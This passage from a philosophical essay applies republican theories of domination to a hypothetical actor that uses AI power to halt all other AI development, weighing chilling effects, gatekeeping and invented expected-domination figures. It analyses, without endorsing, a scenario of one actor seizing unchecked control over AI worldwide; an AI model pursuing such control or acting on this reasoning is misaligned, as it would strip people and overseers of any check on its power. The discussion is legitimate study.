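Pettit argues that either side may be able to end subordination without changing the law, because subordination depends partly on attitudes. His example is Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where the law gives Torvald power over Nora. If her problem is subordination, Pettit says, it is enough that Torvald has goodwill towards her and perhaps regrets his power, but if it is domination, the law has to change.

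By the same reasoning, the halting actor's leaders could stop being the schoolteacher's superiors by refusing to endorse their position. They could turn down gifts and honours, and say they wished nobody had such power. The schoolteacher could also end her subordination by refusing to submit. Pettit finds this moralistic, because it means weaker people may be to blame for their own inferiority.

But Pettit may be making subordination too easy to end. By his own account of Kolodny's theory, using the power, endorsing it and submitting to it are each enough to create subordination, so all three have to be absent. Torvald's regret doesn't end Nora's subordination if she is still afraid of him. The actor's leaders can change their own attitudes, but they can't stop other people from feeling grateful, and people who believe the actor saved their lives will find gratitude hard to avoid. The leaders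 also have to use their power whenever someone starts a dangerous project.

State officials have to use their power too, so Kolodny offers five conditions under which they can do so without being anyone's superior. Applied to the halting actor, they would be:

1. Impersonal reasons justify its power, such as the need to prevent a catastrophe.
2. Its leaders use the power only for those reasons.
3. Their decisions apply to themselves as well as to others.
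4. Everyone has an equal opportunity to influence the decisions.
5. The leaders answer to everyone else for how they use the power, and other people don't have to answer to them in the same way.

The benevolent actor already meets the first two. It fails the third if it builds AI systems that it forbids everyone else to build. To meet the last two, it would have to involve outsiders. Kolodny's standard for equal influence through voting is low, though. Two people have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He accepts that a minority could lose every vote and still meet this standard.

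Kolodny also leaves open whether equal influence is necessary. Pettit adds that it is unclear whether someone must force officials to meet the conditions or whether officials may choose to. If choosing is enough, the promising actor's leaders might subordinate nobody as long as they kept their promises. The schoolteacher would then be nobody's inferior, but the leaders could still lock her account the next morning. Kolodny thinks that words like "mastery" and "servitude" are about inferiority. Pettit replies that people in servitude will surely complain more about their master's power than about their rank, and the schoolteacher's case suggests that he is right.

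### Does a mugger dominate?

Dorothea Gädeke also considers status important, but she treats it as part of domination itself. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, she asks whether an armed mugger in a park dominates everyone he could shoot or only the person he points his gun at.

Gädeke answers by distinguishing two kinds of power. Opportunistic power disappears when circumstances change, as when a passer-by calls the police. Robust power survives such changes because social norms and practices support it, and only robust power is domination. A mugger whom the police would arrest is a physical threat, but he doesn't dominate anyone. If his society tolerates the mugging of women but would punish him for robbing men, he dominates the women he notices in the park but not the men. The difference comes from the many other people whose behaviour keeps the norms in place, whom Gädeke calls peripheral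 agents.

Pettit thinks any mugger dominates his victim, even if the mugger has little power in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a case that favours Gädeke, in which a man who has just escaped from slavery mugs an elderly slaveholder. For the moment he can do what he likes to the slaveholder, but it would be strange to call the escaped man the dominating party when the law still treats him as property.

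Her view has the surprising implication that the halting actor would dominate people less as a hated usurper than as a guardian whom everyone had come to accept. On the day of the decisive act, governments might denounce it, and perhaps nobody would accept its right to decide who can build AI. It would then resemble the ordinary mugger, who has force but no norms behind him. It would begin to dominate people only later, as regulators copied its limits into law and universities asked for its permission before hiring.

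The philosopher Rafeeq Hasan seems willing to accept this kind of result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that even chattel slavery would have been "mere force" if nobody had ever regarded the slaveholders' power as legitimate.

Gädeke could say that an actor that halts AI development dominates people from the first day, unless others could soon have stopped the actor. She says that domination would be endemic in a state of nature, where the lack of institutions systematically favours the strong. If no court or government can restrain the actor, its victims are closer to people in a state of nature than to people in a park with police nearby. The actor's power would also survive a change of circumstances, which is her test for robust power.

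Gädeke thinks an actor can gain robust power over people only if others at least tacitly enable it by failing to constrain it. But people who could not have stopped the actor haven't enabled its power in any ordinary sense. She deliberately leaves out beings like gods or aliens, whose power might need no human support. Her theory covers a company that relies on human engineers and suppliers, but it might not cover one whose AI system could do all their work.

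Kolodny argues that Gädeke's theory is really about social hierarchy, because she thinks being in someone's power matters only if it expresses unequal status. Icardi thinks Gädeke's theory has an advantage over Kolodny's because it can explain complaints against a hierarchy even when no particular person is the superior. Icardi's example is an unemployed person, who has a low position in a capitalist society before she has any boss. A Nigerian graduate who couldn't get AI work without the actor's approval would be in a similar position before she met any of its officials. Kolodny replies that his theory covers such cases, because other people have more power than someone in that position, even if they have none over her.

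### The mob boss

A mob boss who demands protection money from a shopkeeper is a good test of whether domination needs social acceptance. He claims no right to the money and cares only that the shopkeeper pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hasan denies that the mob boss dominates the shopkeeper, while Lovett's approach implies that he does, because his power is unchecked. Lovett worries that theories based on norms cover only the forms of power that are common in their own time. This worry is serious here because nobody has yet lived under a halting actor.

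Gwilym David Blunt agrees with Lovett about the mob boss, but for a different reason. He thinks norms exist in every social relationship, even one between two people with no institution behind them. The boss has enough guns and men to set the rules and treat the shopkeeper as an inferior. The halting actor does this more openly than the boss, since it tells developers what they may build and expects them to obey. On Blunt's view, it could dominate them before anyone accepted its authority.

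Rainer Forst bases his theory on a right to justification, meaning a right to give and receive adequate reasons as free equals. He defines power broadly, as the ability to get people to think or do what they otherwise wouldn't. Much of this power is innocent, as when a teacher shows a student a new way to solve a problem. But a mob boss who threatens a shopkeeper excludes him from any exchange of reasons, because what the shopkeeper thinks he should do no longer matters.

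If the halting actor persuaded a developer to stop by showing him its evidence, it would have used power over him without dominating him. Shutting down his project before he could reply would be domination, even if the actor had excellent reasons and published them the same day.

Blunt, Forst and Lovett seem to be right that the actor's power counts as domination from the first day. Developers would have an obvious complaint as soon as the actor stopped them, even if its power was not yet socially accepted. Gädeke's emphasis on norms is more useful for explaining what happens later. Once regulators, universities and employers rely on the actor's decisions, its power will be harder to remove, even if its leaders want to give it up.

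### What the actor would have to change

The theories ask for different reforms:

- Pettit would still ask for shared control, and Lovett for known rules that reliably bind the actor.
- Kolodny's conditions would require its leaders to live under their own restrictions and answer to everyone else. They would probably also have to give everyone equal influence.
- Gädeke's theory calls for institutions that give everyone equal standing, so other people would have to change how they treat the actor too.
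- On Blunt's view, the actor could no longer decide alone what status other people have in their dealings with it.
- Forst would want democratic institutions in which developers and the public could demand reasons and challenge them as equals.

More strangely, Hasan's view would let the actor avoid the charge of domination by persuading everyone that it had no right to its power, even while it kept all of that power. This is because he doesn't count force as domination if nobody regards it as legitimate. The schoolteacher would be no safer, though Hasan could still condemn the actor for using force.

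The reforms can also conflict. Replacing the leaders with a machine that nobody controls would remove Kolodny's complaint about human superiors. But it would strengthen Forst's complaint if the machine gave no reasons and nobody could change its decisions by objecting.

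## Fear, flattery and self-censorship under a single gatekeeper

Forst's remedy works only if people are willing to demand reasons. A developer might keep quiet because the halting actor could close its laboratory, and a health minister might keep quiet because the country's hospitals run on the actor's AI. If enough people kept quiet, the actor would meet no opposition and could easily conclude that it had done nothing wrong.

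### The eyeball test

Pettit's eyeball test is the usual republican way to judge whether people have cause for this kind of fear. His 1997 book *Republicanism* describes free citizens as people who can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping, because they know that nobody has arbitrary power over them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he used the same test to decide how much protection a society owes its members. The requirement that people's basic liberties be secure is vague, since almost any protection could be stronger. He proposed that people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without having to fawn or flatter.

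In his 2026 version, fear or deference counts only if people have good reason for it and that reason is the others' power to interfere.

What people feel may not match the result. Pettit mentions free people who are fearful only because they are timid, and unfree people who are too brave or defiant to show any fear. A tenant whom the law fully protects may still tremble when her landlord knocks, while a slave may stare his master down. The tenant passes the test and the slave fails it. (Kolodny, by contrast, counts fear of a more powerful person among the things that make someone an inferior.)

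No opinion poll could show whether the halting actor dominates people. If 95% of people said they felt comfortable with it, they might be brave, badly informed or just used to it. Widespread terror wouldn't prove domination either, since people can be terrified of something that has no power over them.

Pettit also allows that people may have good reason to defer to someone whose affection or patronage they want, and that this doesn't make them unfree. A novelist who praises a foundation in the hope of a grant is free as long as the foundation can't harm her if she stops. The actor's defender could say the same of a developer who flatters it to win a prize, but not of one who flatters it to keep his permit. If one office hands out both prizes and permits, a developer may not know which of the two is his reason for flattering it.

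The test doesn't require a law against every misuse of power. Pettit thinks social norms, the desire for esteem or the prospect of ostracism can be enough to keep richer people from using some of their powers against others. Shame might also restrain the people who run the actor, but only if others are willing to criticize them openly. Fear of the actor would weaken this informal check, because the people with the most to criticize would be the developers who need its permission.

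Sparrow applies the eyeball test to superintelligence. He notes that an AI probably wouldn't have eyeballs, and that looking into its security cameras would hardly reassure people that it saw them as equals. People would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs please their owners to get fed. They might live in fear that their luck would run out, and worrying about how it would react would make it harder for them to plan their lives.

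Sparrow applies the test by asking whether people actually look one another in the eye. He thinks the answer shows whether they feel dominated and, if they tend to judge their relationships accurately, whether they are dominated. This version is less reliable than Pettit's because it would give the wrong result for the timid tenant and the defiant slave. That makes little difference to Sparrow's own case, since everyone would have good reason to fear a machine that nobody could resist.

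### Dependence and servility

Skinner, the historian who revived the Roman idea of freedom, argues in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) and later essays that people who know they live at someone's mercy begin to censor themselves, even if nobody threatens them. He draws on Roman historians and their seventeenth-century English readers, who thought that servitude made people servile. Sallust wrote that kings suspect good men more than bad ones and always find other people's merit alarming. Under such a king, able people learn to hide their ability and flatterers get promoted.

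Tacitus's account of a treason trial under the emperor Tiberius shows how one man's power can make others censor themselves. Tiberius lost his temper during the trial and announced to the Senate that he would cast his own vote openly. A senator called Gnaeus Piso asked when he meant to vote. If Tiberius went first, Piso would have something to follow, but if he went last, Piso was afraid of disagreeing with him by accident. Tiberius backed down. Tacitus calls the exchange a trace of dying liberty, because someone had at least dared to mention the problem. He also reports that senators kept flattering Tiberius even though it disgusted him. Tiberius didn't want free citizens, but he used to leave the Senate muttering that these men were fit to be slaves.

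Carter and Kramer might deny that a developer who keeps quiet has lost any freedom if the actor would never have punished him for speaking up. But his silence does harm whether or not he has lost freedom, and they can count that harm without accepting the republican theory.

### How criticism could fade without an order

Suppose a university laboratory in Nairobi needs the halting actor's approval every spring to keep training AI systems for medical research. In January, one of its researchers finishes a paper arguing that the actor's limits are much too strict. The actor has never punished a critic, and the head of the laboratory thinks the paper has only a 2% chance of hurting the application. But a refusal would put forty people out of work, while every laboratory in the world would share the benefits of a better rule. She asks the researcher not to publish it until the approval comes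 through, and the following year he picks a safer topic.

The head of the laboratory is protecting her staff, and many others would reason the same way. A software company that depends on the actor's AI tells its employees to be careful at conferences. A minister drops an awkward question from a speech because she is about to negotiate access to a diagnostic system for her country's hospitals. None of these people has received an order, and none is a coward. Sparrow notes that many women and many employees already know what it is like to work out what a powerful person wants and avoid provoking him.

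Even the actor's honest decisions could make self-censorship worse. Suppose it refuses 10% of applications purely on their merits, and 50 of the applicants have criticised it in the past year. If their applications are typical, about five of these critics will be refused. The actor knows that the criticism played no part, but the other applicants don't, and they will talk about those five refusals for years. The actor could publish its reasons for each refusal, except where doing so would show people how to build something dangerous, and those unexplained refusals may look the most suspicious to outsiders.

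The schoolteacher in Lagos needs no permit and may never fear the actor. She would still hear less criticism of it on the radio, and she might reasonably infer that there is little to criticise.

### What the actor would stop hearing

A well-meaning gatekeeper still has to find out whether its rules are doing harm. Many of the people who could tell it also need its permission. They know what its limits prevent, which dangerous methods its inspectors overlook and which of its officials are bullies.

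Suppose the actor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new rule is harmful, and asks an expert. A secure expert will object to a harmful rule nine times out of ten and never to a harmless one, so if she stays silent, the actor can lower its estimate to about 2%. A frightened expert might object to a harmful rule only one time in ten, so her silence would lower the estimate only to about 18%. If the actor didn't realise that she was frightened, it would be far more confident in the rule than it should be.

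The economist Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows that flattery and self-censorship don't require fear. When a manager can judge a worker's findings only by comparing them with her own impressions, a worker who wants a good assessment has reason to report what he thinks she already believes, even if she sincerely wants the truth. A benevolent actor that rewarded experts for good judgement would have the same difficulty wherever it had no better measure of it than its own opinion.

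The actor could measure some effects of its rules without asking anyone, by counting hospital deaths or failed businesses. These counts would be less useful for detecting harms such as a medicine that nobody discovered because the research never started. The actor could also run anonymous surveys, but these would help only if people believed in the anonymity, and people might not believe it of an actor that can see what is running on every computer in the world. Reading private messages would give the actor better information until people learned to be careful in private too. Later generations of leaders might never hear an honest objection, and their goodwill would then be based on a false picture of what people wanted.

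### Evidence of chilling effects

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences. Measuring this effect is difficult because it means counting things that people didn't say.

*Chilling Effects* (Jonathon Penney, 2016) compares Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about the American government's internet surveillance. Penney chose 48 articles on subjects connected with terrorism, using keywords that the Department of Homeland Security looked for on social media, and tracked their monthly page views over 32 months. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30% after the news, depending on the method, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards, even though reading the articles was still legal and no official had told anyone to stop.

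The study can't prove that fear caused the fall. Penney could not randomly assign readers to hear about the surveillance, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing happened in April 2013, less than two months before the disclosures, so some decline by the summer would not be surprising. Penney used groups of less sensitive articles for comparison, which helps, but we can't tell from page views who stopped reading or why.

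Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in different data. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries, after asking people to rate how sensitive each term was. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. This supports Penney's conclusion, though it relies on the same event and so can't rule out the effect of other changes that summer. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), however, found that the disclosures only briefly affected people's interest in protecting their privacy. Perhaps people avoided a few alarming words and otherwise behaved as before.

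Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment *Under Surveillance* (2016) comes closer to public criticism. She reminded some of her 255 participants about government surveillance and then asked how willing they would be to comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. Among those who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder made people less willing to speak when they believed most others disagreed with them. This is one fairly small study of what people said they would do. If the result holds more widely, though, it is a problem for a benevolent actor, because people who accept its power as justified might be the quickest to censor themselves.

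In all these studies, the government could prosecute people, but they did not need its permission to work. Someone who needs a permit every year has more to lose from one careless remark, so the effect could be larger under an actor that can halt AI development. It could also be smaller if decades of mild treatment taught people that criticism was safe.

### Silence around AI companies

AI companies have had more direct ways to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused anyway. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI removed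 the terms from its standard paperwork and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual.

By Pettit's definition, this threat was interference even though OpenAI never carried it out. It is a cruder case than the laboratory in Nairobi, where nobody needs a written threat. Nobody can say how many former employees would have criticised the company without the threat, because some may have had no complaints. But while the threat stayed secret, outsiders would have taken their silence for contentment.

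Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies' terms of use discourage outside researchers from testing the safety of their models. A researcher who tries to make a model behave dangerously looks much like someone who wants to misuse it, so she has reason to fear that the company will suspend her account or even sue her. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith. The paper makes a plausible case that the fear exists, but does not measure how much research people abandoned because of it.

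Sparrow also suspects that money influences writers on friendly AI. He thinks it more than a little self-serving for them to ignore the harm of power that goes unused when many of them are funded by organisations with vast power over their own users. These writers might hold the same views without the money, however, as many philosophers do.

### Gatekeepers with competitors

OpenAI already decides who may use the most dangerous abilities of its models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company therefore planned to restrict the strongest of these functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI admitted that this would also keep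 some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences. Astra's safeguards might also mistake harmless work for misuse, and a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would then stop.

In November OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that all approved customers in the same programme would get access over the following weeks. OpenAI had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, so a security researcher without access is at a considerable disadvantage.

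The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes a $1 billion initiative to support security professionals in OpenAI's access programme who protect electricity grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The new model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. There are sensible reasons for these measures, but they may leave some researchers dependent on one company for both tools and money while it monitors what they do.

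Some of them still complain about it. According to The Vanguard USA, security researchers have said that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the guardrails from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their complaints are evidence against a strong chilling effect today, but weaker evidence about a world with one supplier, because these critics have other models to turn to, and anyone too worried to complain would not appear in the news. Comparing what researchers say about OpenAI before and after they come to depend on its tools would be more informative.

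The case of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, shows what can happen when a supplier distrusts a customer. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its takeover of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop providing its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not supply any new ones before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

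The cutoff never took place, because OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The tool, by then called Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra. The agreement also included stronger protections on how customers could use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

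Even a completed cutoff would have done limited damage. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell. Developers could have used their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through other companies' cloud services. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to keep increasing the computing power behind its models in Cursor.

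International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes two very different reactions. Truell wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and that he was talking to OpenAI's team to resolve the matter. Musk wrote "I couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders "utterly untrustworthy". This contrast is weak evidence, since Truell was negotiating and Musk had been feuding with Altman for years. But Musk was free to be rude partly because SpaceX makes its own Grok models, and an actor that halted AI development would have stopped work on those too.

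## Non-domination as a goal and as a limit on action

A republican could still defend the decisive act. The actor that halts AI development dominates people, but so might the developers it stops, if they could risk everyone's lives and nobody could prevent them. Republicans who want to minimize domination may have to accept one master to get rid of several worse ones. Others think that nobody may ever make himself a master, so they have to reject the act even if that leads to more domination.

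### Promoting and honouring

Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, while honouring it means respecting it in one's own conduct, even if that results in less of it overall. A pacifist honours peace by refusing to fight, but someone who wants to promote peace might fight a short war to prevent a long one.

McBride (2015) explains in *Freedom as non-domination* that Pettit wants the state to promote non-domination. Pettit thinks a theory that merely honours freedom, as a follower of Kant might, is less useful, mainly because he wants a theory of justice that people could carry out in the world as it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks that political doctrines work best when they concentrate on very few values, and that promoting non-domination will bring about many other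 good things.

McBride doubts that promoting freedom means much unless gains in it can be measured. Economists who want to promote welfare have ways of adding it up, but Pettit offers the eyeball test, which a Kantian could use just as well.

Republicans also treat non-domination as a limit. Cotton's *Lovett’s Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice* says that the state's goal is to prevent domination by private people, and that the need to avoid dominating people itself limits how it may pursue that goal. Pettit calls these the horizontal and vertical problems. A police force that protects people from muggers deals with the horizontal problem, but if it answers to nobody, it creates a vertical one. The halting actor is like this police force. To defend it, a republican first has to show that the developers were dominating people.

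### The developers' power over everyone else

In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. A father whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit said the company needed real-world experience, but he did not want to be its "real-world mistake". His wife added that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part. The cars never injured the family, so if Google wronged them, it did so only by putting them at risk.

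Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that imposing a risk on people can wrong them by dominating them. Someone who can expose others to danger without any check decides what they can safely do, and they can't avoid, resist or contest his decision. Other philosophers explain the wrong differently. Aaron James appeals to people's interest in controlling the risks they face, and John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's way, which leaves them fewer safe paths. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept much of this but think these accounts leave out what is wrong with one person holding such power over another.

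If Yudkowsky is even roughly right about the danger, AI developers fit this description better than Google did. The residents of Chandler could at least protest locally, and the trial eventually stopped. The schoolteacher in Lagos can't move away from a risk to the whole planet, and she can't vote in the countries where the leading companies work.

One difficulty is that no developer intends a catastrophe, and McBride quotes Pettit's view that only more or less intentional obstacles count as interference, since otherwise we couldn't distinguish what people do to one another from bad luck. But a developer can knowingly impose a risk without wanting the harm. Just as a fine replaces an option with a more expensive one, a known 10% chance of death replaces the schoolteacher's option of teaching until she retires with a gamble on living that long. This reply works only against developers who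 know about the risk, so the charge of domination is, oddly, stronger against companies that warn the public about their own work than against those that sincerely believe there is no danger.

Lovett's early account creates another difficulty because it holds that domination requires a social relationship, in which the best choice for each side depends on what the other does. Cotton objects with the example of a factory that dumps waste on a neighbouring farm. The farmer is too poor to pay the factory's owner to stop, and the owner ignores pleas and has plenty of lawyers and guards. The factory will pollute whatever the farmer does, so they have no social relationship in this sense, and Lovett's account implies that the factory doesn't dominate the farmer. The schoolteacher is in the farmer's position, because nothing she does affects what the developers choose. It would be strange if the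 developers didn't dominate her just because she was too weak for them to notice. Lovett could say that the factory wrongs the farmer in some other way, but then preventing that wrong would not count as reducing domination.

### Equally matched gunslingers

Developers might also dominate one another. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae discusses the philosopher Andreas Schmidt's example of a Wild West town where everyone is a superb shot. Whoever draws first will almost certainly kill the other person, and nobody will avenge or prosecute the killing. The residents have equal and unchecked power. Schmidt concludes that they dominate one another, which philosophers call mutual domination.

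MacRae thinks domination requires unequal power. He argues that if equals could dominate one another, domination would no longer be a kind of mastery or a denial of equal status, and the theory would no longer account for what seems wrong in its standard cases, such as the kindly slave master and the benevolent despot. He grants that Schmidt's view is coherent, but thinks it would change the concept of domination more than most republicans realise.

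Suppose six companies could each build a system that would kill everyone. On Schmidt's view, the companies dominate one another, so the decisive act would end some domination even among them. On MacRae's view, they are equals until one of them carries out the decisive act, which would introduce domination among them.

Schmidt seems to have the better case, at least by the eyeball test. The gunslingers fail it because they have excellent reason to be afraid, even if they defer to nobody. But the defence of the decisive act doesn't depend on this dispute, because the schoolteacher has no gun. Before the act, six companies have unchecked power over whether she lives, and afterwards one actor does.

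Replacing six masters with one may not be progress. If the gunslingers appointed a sheriff who could outshoot them all and answered to nobody, each would have only the sheriff to fear, but with more reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns republicans to watch for new kinds of arbitrary power in laws meant to make people freer.

Banning AI research without a single enforcer is difficult too. Sparrow favors a ban like the one on chemical weapons. That treaty has inspectors and relies on member states to police their own territory and put pressure on one another. This avoids giving anyone the power of a halting actor, but Syria used sarin after joining the treaty, according to international investigators. Occasional failures may be tolerable in a ban on chemical weapons, but if one unsafe AGI could kill everyone, a ban on building it would have to work every time.

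### A century in numbers

A republican who treats non-domination as a goal has to compare the domination the act would create with the domination it would prevent. Suppose we could score how dominated a typical person is each year, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (totally), and add up the scores over 100 years. The figures below are invented.

Without the decisive act, there is a 20% chance that someone builds a system that immediately takes complete control of humanity and keeps it for the whole century. Otherwise the score stays at 0.1, as it might in a fairly decent society with some bad employers and corrupt officials. The act rules out this catastrophe, but the halting actor's power raises the score to 0.6. After ten years, the actor returns the power with probability *p*, and the score falls to 0.1. Otherwise the actor keeps the power for good.

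| | Chance | Total over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No act, catastrophe | 20% | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| No act, no catastrophe | 80% | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
| Act, power returned | *p* | 10 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.1 = 15 |
| Act, power kept | 1 − *p* | 100 × 0.6 = 60 |

The expected total without the act is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. With the act it is 15*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 45*p*. This is less than 28 only if *p* is more than 32/45, or about 71%. So the goal of minimising domination favours the act only if the actor is fairly likely to give up its power.

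The answer changes a good deal if any one of the assumptions changes:

| Changed assumption | Chance of return needed |
|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe is 10%, not 20% | 91% |
| The risk of catastrophe is 5% | The act is worse even if return is certain |
| The act reduces the risk to 5% but doesn't remove it | 80% |
| Without the act, unchecked developers keep the score at 0.3 even if there is no catastrophe | 36% |
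| The actor's power is so narrow that its score is 0.25, not 0.6 | None |

The fourth row shows why it matters whether imposing a risk is domination. If it is, as Maheshwari and Nyholm argue, developers dominate people even in years when they take risks and nothing goes wrong, and the case for stopping them is much stronger. The last row favors an actor that can only halt very large training runs. Such an actor could keep its power for the whole century and still leave people with less expected domination than if it had never acted.

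So far the act has been compared with doing nothing, but someone who defends it by counting domination has to compare it with the best alternative. Suppose several governments could halve the risk by agreeing on regulation, as Critch hopes, without adding any domination of their own. The expected total would fall from 28 to 19, and the act would be better only if the chance of return were above 91%.

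A score for a typical person also doesn't show who loses freedom. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky object that Pettit's theory ignores the separateness of persons, because it could justify sacrificing some people's freedom to give others more. McBride answers that Pettit wants to increase the freedom of distinct individuals, not a pool of welfare that belongs to nobody in particular. But anyone who adds up domination across people can still accept more domination of one person in exchange for less of another. An act that gave the actor total control over ten thousand engineers could slightly lower the average level of domination among eight billion people. Pettit can rule out such an act only by also requiring that everyone be equally free.

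### When the catastrophe kills everyone

In the example, people survive the catastrophe but live under a terrible master. Yudkowsky expects extinction instead, which changes the result in a way few republicans would welcome.

Suppose the 20% risk is that everyone dies at the start of the century. Nobody can dominate the dead, so the total in that case is 0, not 100. The expected total without the act falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8. With the act it is still at least 15, even if the actor is certain to return its power. Someone whose only aim was to minimise domination would therefore never favour the act, however high the risk of extinction. A higher risk would strengthen their preference for doing nothing.

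The philosopher R. N. Smart raised a similar problem in 1958 for the view that we should minimise suffering, which seemed to imply that a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race should do so. The name of Lovett's theory, "justice as minimising domination", invites the same objection. He could reply that his theory is only about how societies can be just, and that there are reasons against extinction besides its injustice. This reply is sensible, but it means that the strongest reason for the decisive act would come from outside his theory.

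Instead of minimising domination, republicans could maximise the years that people live without it, counting a year with a domination score of 0.1 as 0.9 of a free year. Extinction then produces no free years. Without the act, the expected total is 0.8 × 90 = 72 free years. With the act, it is 85 if the actor returns its power and 40 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of return, the act is better when 40 + 45*p* is more than 72, which again requires *p* to be above 71%.

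The revised goal fits Pettit better, since he writes about people enjoying non-domination, which the dead cannot do. But adding people can also raise the total number of free years. Twenty billion people who are 40% free produce 8 billion free years annually, more than the 7.2 billion produced by eight billion people who are 90% free. By this measure, a halting actor that kept its power but presided over a much larger population would have improved the world.

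A simpler solution is to accept that other things matter besides non-domination. Pettit agrees, but he also expects that a society that secures equal freedom will also have taken care of many other values. If securing freedom means removing domination, this expectation fails most completely in the case of extinction, which would end all domination along with everything else people care about. A republican who also values people's lives can prefer, without this arithmetic, that humanity survive under domination rather than die out. She then has to say how much domination she would accept for the sake of survival, and she can't work that out from a theory of domination.

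### People who do not exist yet

Both the developers and the actor who halts their work could affect people born long after them. In *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity* (2017), Corey Katz asks whether the republican idea of domination makes sense when the powerful and those subject to them never live at the same time. He is responding to the claim that people today dominate future generations by changing the climate.

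There are good reasons to doubt that unchecked power over future people is domination. Future people can't flatter anyone alive today or stay out of their way, so on Lovett's early account there is no social relationship. They are in the position of Cotton's farmer, except that they can't complain. The claim may also be too broad. Every generation has some unchecked power over the next, and if all of it were domination, nobody could ever have been free of it. This would be another case of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cheap domination.

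But generations overlap, and they don't all have equal power over those who follow. Parents who spend the family savings leave their grandchildren with fewer options, but the grandchildren can earn more. An actor that makes its control permanent decides which basic liberties anyone will ever have. Its successors will be there to dominate future people in the ordinary sense once they are born, so we can see what is wrong with permanent control without a theory of domination across time.

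Extinction is different because it prevents future people from existing, and nobody can dominate someone who is never born. Future people would therefore have a republican complaint against a halting actor that kept its power, but not against developers who caused extinction. So counting future generations should make the act even less attractive to someone who wants to minimise domination, but more attractive to someone who wants to maximise free years. If the example runs for 1,000 years, the second person needs a 65% chance of return instead of 71%, because ten bad years matter less in a longer history.

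The figures are also less reliable over the longer period. Power that the actor returns after ten years could be seized again in the next century, and power that it keeps might collapse. Nobody can sensibly estimate *p* for a thousand years.

### A limit that totals cannot override

Some republicans would reject the whole calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forst suggests treating non-domination as a side-constraint, which is a limit on what people may do even to get good results. On this view, each person owes it to others not to dominate them, and the halting actor can't excuse itself by pointing out that other developers would have been worse.

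It isn't obvious what such a constraint would forbid, because domination consists in having power over others, whether or not one uses it. The actor already dominates its rivals once it knows that it could stop them. If it then leaves them alone, it honours their freedom no more than a kind slave master honours his slaves' freedom. To do so, it would have to destroy its system or put it under other people's control. The constraint therefore applies before the decisive act, when a company decides whether to acquire the power.

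A defender of the act can object that this lets the company avoid doing wrong itself but leaves everyone else worse off. If it destroys its system, the remaining developers will keep risking the schoolteacher's life. It seems perverse to care so much about non-domination that one refuses to reduce domination.

But the constraint may be less strict than it looks. The philosopher Rahul Kumar says that a drunk driver who speeds past other people takes their lives in his hands without justification. A passer-by who takes the driver's keys for the night doesn't become his master, as long as he can get them back in the morning and can complain to the police if she had no good reason. She would be his master if she kept the keys, and a tyrant if she took the keys to every car in town because anyone might drive drunk one day.

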